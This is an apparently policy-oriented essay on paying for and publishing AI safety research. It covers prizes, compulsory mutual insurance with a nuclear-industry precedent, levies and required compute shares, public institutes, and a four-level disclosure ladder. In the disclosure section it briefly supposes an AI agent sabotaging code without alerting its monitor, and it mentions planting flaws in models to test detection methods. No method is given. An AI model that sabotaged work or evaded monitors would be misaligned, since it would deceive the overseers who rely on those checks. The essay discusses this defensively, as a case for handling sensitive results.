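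Another reader proposed a $1 billion fund to reward whoever did the most to make things go well in each of ten years, starting in 2027. Ten juries, one a year, would judge each of those years, and each jury would award $10 million. Later juries could correct earlier juries' mistakes, and nobody could tailor their work to a fixed test. But researchers would find it hard to predict what a jury would value ten years later, and many couldn't wait that long to be paid.

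None of these proposals includes a confidential evaluator or an offer for methods that companies already keep secret. Delaney suggests limiting some alignment prizes to people outside frontier companies, since cash is more likely to motivate them. The Alignment Research Center's first prize of $50,000 could pay for months of an independent researcher's time, but it wouldn't persuade a frontier developer to disclose a method that brings in millions of dollars in sales.

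## Levies, compulsory insurance and public institutes as sources of open research

Governments could pay for research whose results everyone can use from the start, which would avoid negotiations over access to completed work that is kept secret. The money could come from insurance premiums, a levy on developers or the public budget. Each source gives someone control over the research, and whoever has that control may have reasons to keep the results private.

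### Insurance as a shared research fund

An insurer pays for accidents its customers cause, so it gains from research that makes accidents rarer. Trout argues that compulsory insurance could therefore act as a research fund for the whole industry. In the earlier example, a project costs 10 and is worth 6 to each of five developers. If that 6 is a reduction in expected accident claims, five insurers with one customer each would not fund the project, but a single insurer covering all five would save 30 by spending 10.

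Trout prefers a mutual insurer, which belongs to its policyholders and returns any surplus to them. A law that pushed developers into a mutual would in effect force them into a joint venture on safety research. If developers failed to set up a mutual, the government could make insurance companies form a joint underwriting association, a pool that shares a risk none of them wants to insure alone. Trout expects such a pool to charge more than a mutual and probably invest less in preventing accidents, which gives developers a reason to choose the mutual.

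Either way, one insurer would probably have a monopoly. Competition can weaken an insurer's incentive to do research, because once it has paid to make a customer safer, a rival can offer that customer a lower premium. Trout cites evidence, including work on Swiss housing insurance, that monopoly insurers invest more in preventing losses.

The law would apply only to the few frontier developers and to certain catastrophes, such as biological attacks or failures of critical infrastructure. Each developer would need about $2 billion or more of insurance. Trout would also ban captives, the insurance subsidiaries that companies such as Microsoft use to insure themselves, because a captive gains nothing from making other developers safer.

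Insurers told Trout they might charge 6% to 10% of the maximum payout for cover of a few hundred million dollars. If a mutual could offer $2 billion of cover at 10%, each developer would pay $200 million a year, and five would pay $1 billion. Most of that would have to go into reserves for claims. If the mutual spent 5% of these premiums on research, that would be $50 million a year, compared with about $36 million for the whole first round of the UK's Alignment Project. The 5% is an assumption, and a mutual could spend much less.

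Trout concedes that insurers wouldn't pay for speculative new ways of building AI that are unrelated to their customers' existing products. They would be more likely to fund tests for dangerous abilities and methods of controlling untrustworthy AI agents. The distant and speculative work that companies already neglect would still need another source of money.

Insurance can also make companies less careful, because the insurer pays for part of the damage. Insurers try to prevent this by inspecting customers and charging careless ones more, but they have almost no data on AI catastrophes to base prices on. Trout replies that a government agency would face the same problem, and that an insurer can require particular precautions even if it can't price the risk exactly.

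### The nuclear precedent

Trout's main precedent is American nuclear power. In the industry's early years, electricity companies largely refused to build plants because they couldn't get affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required plant operators to carry insurance, clarified who would be liable for an accident and promised government help with very large losses. Insurance companies responded by forming a pool, American Nuclear Insurers, whose engineers regularly inspect plants. The pool charges higher premiums to plants that do badly.

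The insurers appear to have judged the risk well. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected one serious accident per 400 years of reactor operation, while a government-commissioned report had estimated one per 20,000 years. A 1992 study of actual accidents found that the insurers' estimate was closer to the real rate. This is encouraging for AI, where insurers would also have to price a catastrophe that has rarely or never happened.

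The evidence on preventing accidents is more mixed. A reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, although its operator had insurance from the pool. Since 1975, the law had also required all operators to share the cost of a major accident at any plant, but they would pay only after it happened.

Nuclear operators formed their own mutual insurer only after the Three Mile Island accident. They also created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, conducts research and collects good practices. The mutual insures only members of the institute and uses the institute's inspections to set premiums. Trout credits this arrangement with substantially raising safety standards across the industry.

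Trout concludes that mutuals work better than investor-owned insurers like those in the pool. But the accident also frightened the industry into cooperating, and the federal regulator could take away a plant's licence. One case isn't enough to separate these causes. The case also provides more evidence about inspections and operating standards than about research, so it only partly supports using insurance to fund research.

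Car insurance is a more direct example of insurers doing research. Insurers developed crash tests long before the federal road safety agency did, and later lobbied for compulsory airbags. However, car insurers' customers are mostly drivers, so the insurers had to influence carmakers from outside. An AI mutual could give its results directly to the few developers it insured.

### Whether an insurer would publish

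A mutual insurer has good reason to share research with its members but much less reason to share it with anyone else. Compulsory insurance, like the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, would therefore tend to produce what Blomquist and colleagues call a "club good", which only members can use.

The nuclear industry has withheld a lot of information from the public. The institute's safety ratings are usually private. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the manufacturer, damaging evidence about both companies began to emerge, and other plant owners pressed them to settle. The institute did once give the federal regulator damaging information about a plant owner, which helped force out two of the company's executives. This shows that the institute was willing to inform officials when pressure from other operators failed, but not that it would inform the public.

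An insurer can also reduce claims by making harm harder to prove. Trout cites research on cyber insurers that hire lawyers who bury damaging information. The danger is greater if courts hold a developer liable only when it falls below the industry's usual standard of care. A published study of a better safeguard could raise that standard, and the insurer would then pay more claims. Trout therefore favours strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was.

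If the law covered every frontier developer, sharing research only with members would still get new safeguards to the companies whose models pose the greatest danger, including any outside the Frontier Model Forum. But universities, smaller companies and foreign developers might get nothing. Legislators could fix this by requiring the mutual to publish any research paid for with compulsory premiums, except details that would help an attacker.

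Publication would also make it harder for members to hold back a safeguard together, as the government accused the carmakers of doing. Trout suggests the law could protect members from antitrust claims over safety practices. If it did, outsiders would have even more need to see the research.

### Required shares and levies

A government could require developers to spend a share of their resources on safety research, or collect a levy and give the money to an independent fund. The fund could then choose the projects and require publication, whereas a spending requirement leaves the developer in charge of the work.

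Most proposals that give percentages are for required or voluntary shares. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) lists several, and *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, adds one without a fixed figure.

| Source | Share for safety | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years | Voluntary pledge |
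| Yoshua Bengio and others, 2024 | At least a third of AI research budgets, including work on ethical use | Recommendation |
| Anthropic, 2026 | About 6% of its research computing power in one week | Reported use |
| AI Futures Project | An unspecified minimum share of computing power | Proposed legal requirement |

These figures are shares of different things, so they aren't directly comparable. Anthropic's 6%, for example, leaves out the computing power that serves customers. OpenAI's pledge also shows the weakness of voluntary promises. It was for work on controlling superhuman AI, and OpenAI disbanded the team doing it before the four years were up.

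The Institute for Progress suggests a conditional version. If AI systems that do AI research crossed an agreed threshold of danger, the government would give companies incentives to shift resources toward making such research safer or spreading useful applications. This would avoid the cost of a permanent requirement, but somebody would have to detect the danger in time.

Levies for safety research are less developed. Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones ended a 2025 paper by asking whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research. Other proposed levies would mostly pay for something else. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes US Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund, which would collect contributions from technology companies for workers, infrastructure and environmental protection. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, recommend studying a surcharge on the use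 of AI models, aimed at limiting economic damage from automation. They warn that companies might pass the cost on to customers and that the surcharge could discourage innovation.

### What a levy would raise

If a developer had a research budget of $10 billion a year, a 1% levy on it would raise $100 million, nearly three times the Alignment Project's first round. A 5% levy would raise $500 million. If the developer had to devote a third of the budget to safety, as Bengio and others recommended, it would spend about $3.3 billion.

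Voluntary giving can raise more than a levy. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion to several causes, including technical work to help society withstand harm from AI. A 1% levy on the developer in the example would take 250 years to raise as much. But the Foundation decides how to divide its money, whereas a law could reserve a levy for published safety research.

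A levy might also replace research that companies would have paid for themselves. Suppose a developer already spends $600 million on safety and responds to a $100 million levy by cutting its own spending to $500 million. Total spending stays the same, but $100 million moves from research the developer may keep private to research the fund can publish. That could still be worthwhile for a method that outsiders can develop, but it would be a loss if the developer cut tests that only it could run on its newest model.

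The law would also have to specify who pays the levy. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests that annual spending on AI research or computing power could determine which companies come under frontier AI regulation, and a levy could use the same threshold. Developers just below the threshold would have a reason to stay there, unless the levy applied only to spending above it.

A fixed levy doesn't reward companies for being careful. Trout's example is America's Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which gets most of its money from a tax on each barrel of oil. A careful company pays the same per barrel as a careless one. A levy could fund research into safeguards, but regulators would still have to make companies use them.

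*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* argues that a tax on the industry would give AI oversight a steady income. A levy could do the same for research, avoiding the uncertainty around the Alignment Project's future rounds. However, politicians could divert the money to more popular causes or appoint a board that avoided studies embarrassing to the government. An independent board with fixed terms would reduce that risk. The fund's income would still depend on the industry's spending, so it would shrink if developers slowed down, even for safety reasons.

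### Relabelling product work as safety research

A required share lets the developer decide what counts as safety research, a problem that a levy mostly avoids. A developer told to raise its safety spending from $600 million to $1 billion could relabel $400 million of product work, such as training chatbots on human feedback, as safety research and change nothing else.

Monitoring computing power would catch only some of this. Gan cites research suggesting that cloud companies can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, but this doesn't reveal the purpose of the training. Even an honest developer would have trouble separating safety work from capability work, because the two are entangled.

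The AI Futures Project would ideally make the required safety research transparent, which would partly deter developers from relabelling product research as safety research. If only work published in enough detail for others to use counted towards the requirement, a developer that relabelled valuable product research would give it away to competitors. The developer could still meet the requirement with obsolete or trivial results, so independent reviewers would have to check the quality.

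Gan models the separate problem of where the computing power should come from. One developer starts with 50% of its computing power in research on making models more capable, 5% in safety research and 45% in serving customers. Taking more from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive, while taking it from capability research delays them and gives safety researchers more time. Which choice is cheaper depends largely on how much of the computing power used for capability research could serve customers once that research was finished.

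In Gan's main scenario, customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received while the most advanced AI was under development. This lets the safety share rise to about 15%, and spending more of it early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. Gan takes the 75% from the AI Futures Project as an assumption, not an estimate. Gan also assumes diminishing returns, so doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

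The model assumes that a regulator can see and enforce how the developer uses its computing power. It therefore leaves out relabelling, which in practice could cancel much of the benefit. It also doesn't cover whether the developer publishes what it learns.

### Public and international institutes

A public institute could do the research with its own staff and be required to publish it. It would have no commercial product to protect, although it might still face pressure to please the government.

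Without access to frontier models, such an institute could work on theory, build tests, study openly available models and try to reproduce published results. It could also plant flaws in small models and check whether a proposed safety method detects them. It couldn't check a company's claims about an unreleased model or find problems that appear only in the most capable systems. It would also lack company records like those OpenAI used to study GPT-6 Astra.

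The institute would therefore need developers' cooperation for some of the most important work, and developers could demand a say over publication in return. A law could strengthen the institute's position. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examines OpenAI's June 2026 proposal to make testing by CAISI compulsory before a model's release, without giving CAISI the power to block the release. Under such a law, developers couldn't refuse access for fear of a bad result. But the law would also have to specify what CAISI could publish, and CAISI would need enough staff to do the tests.

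One solution is to give the company a fixed period, such as 30 days, to check a report for trade secrets and security risks, but no veto over its conclusions. The company could ask an independent reviewer to remove a passage. This would protect an unreleased model's design without letting the company suppress an embarrassing score.

Several countries could instead build their own advanced models together. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* recommends that "bridge powers" share research and the cost of pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training a model. Bridge powers are countries that can't match the leading AI powers alone. The blueprint cites CERN, the European physics laboratory, and Airbus as precedents. They set very different examples for a safety institute, because CERN publishes its science and Airbus sells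 aircraft. The blueprint also presents reliable AI as a market opportunity, which could give members a commercial reason to keep their best safety methods private.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international agency that would monitor national rules, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear programmes. It also suggests that the United States and its allies train frontier models together in a public-private partnership. Researchers in the partnership could study a frontier model without asking a competitor for access. But the members would probably treat the model as a strategic asset, and security rules could restrict publication as much as a company's contract does.

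Cost is another objection, since countries can free-ride on each other's research. Blomquist and colleagues point out that a state may still act alone if its own benefit exceeds the whole cost. A country that would gain $300 million from a $100 million institute should fund it even if nobody else contributes. A single government can redirect its institute after an election, as the United States did when it renamed its AI Safety Institute and changed the institute's priorities. An international body is harder to redirect, but its members may take years to agree on a programme.

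### A disclosure ladder as a condition of funding

Some results will be too dangerous to publish in full, whoever pays for the research. Navaie (2026) proposes a ladder with four levels of disclosure in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. A funder could write this ladder into a grant agreement so that researchers know before they start how any exception to publication will work.

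Suppose a publicly funded team finds a way for an AI agent to sabotage code without alerting the system that monitors it. The funder could apply a different level to each part of the results:

| Level | What researchers release | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| L0, public | Code, data, tests and results | How often the monitor failed |
| L1, public with redactions | The same, without dangerous details | Test code without the successful attacks |
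| L2, controlled access | Sensitive material, only to approved outsiders | Successful attacks, shared with other developers and researchers |
| L3, delayed release | The reason for the delay now, and the material later | A tool that generates new attacks |

Navaie compares this to drug companies, which publish trial plans and side effects but not the drug's recipe. Similarly, outsiders could check the evidence for a safety claim without learning everything needed to copy or misuse the work.

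A committee would decide each restriction. It would include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer not involved in the study and at least one outside expert. If the subject involved proprietary knowledge, a company could use its own safety team instead of the outside expert, but the committee would still need a named outside reviewer for research said to reduce catastrophic risk. For claims used to justify releasing a model or making policy, Navaie requires a standing body that keeps minutes, like the boards that approve medical research.

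The committee would have to record five things:

1. who could misuse the material, and how
2. how likely and how serious the harm would be
3. whether redaction or controlled access could prevent it
4. which level of disclosure applies
5. a date or condition for reviewing the decision.

A public log would show the type of material withheld, its level, the review date and the names of the committee members who signed. Outsiders could challenge the restriction, the committee's independence or a delay past the review date. A new committee would hear the challenge, and at least half its members must have had no part in the original decision.

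The review date doesn't guarantee release. If the team in the example set a date of 1 September 2027, the committee would have to consider wider access on that date, but it could decide to keep waiting. A funder could make release automatic unless the committee justified another delay in writing, and could hold back the last part of the grant until there was either a release or a written justification.

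Navaie intends the ladder to protect trade secrets as well as security, but the committee's five questions are about misuse. They don't help the committee decide whether a company may delay publication to keep its lead over competitors. A funder that wants open research should either refuse commercial delays or set a short maximum, such as the three months Google.org allows. Otherwise, companies would have an incentive to describe commercial secrets as security risks.

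A government funder could misuse the security exception too, by pressing the committee to withhold a result that embarrassed the funder. Naming the members and allowing appeals makes this harder. The funder could also agree to have no representative on the committee.

Publishing results doesn't ensure that anyone checks them. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break its main claim. Only one person assessed the papers, and the sample was so small that the true share with such a check could be as high as 28%. Navaie recommends that funders spend 5% to 10% of their safety research budgets on teams that try to refute important claims. With the $100 million from the 1% levy, that would be $5 million to $10 million a year.

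These checks take time and money, and a company that adopted them on its own would bear costs its competitors avoided. If a funder requires them of every recipient and pays for them, none falls behind the others. Navaie also wants funders to provide shared testing tools and computing power, because small research teams might otherwise struggle to meet requirements that large companies could easily afford.
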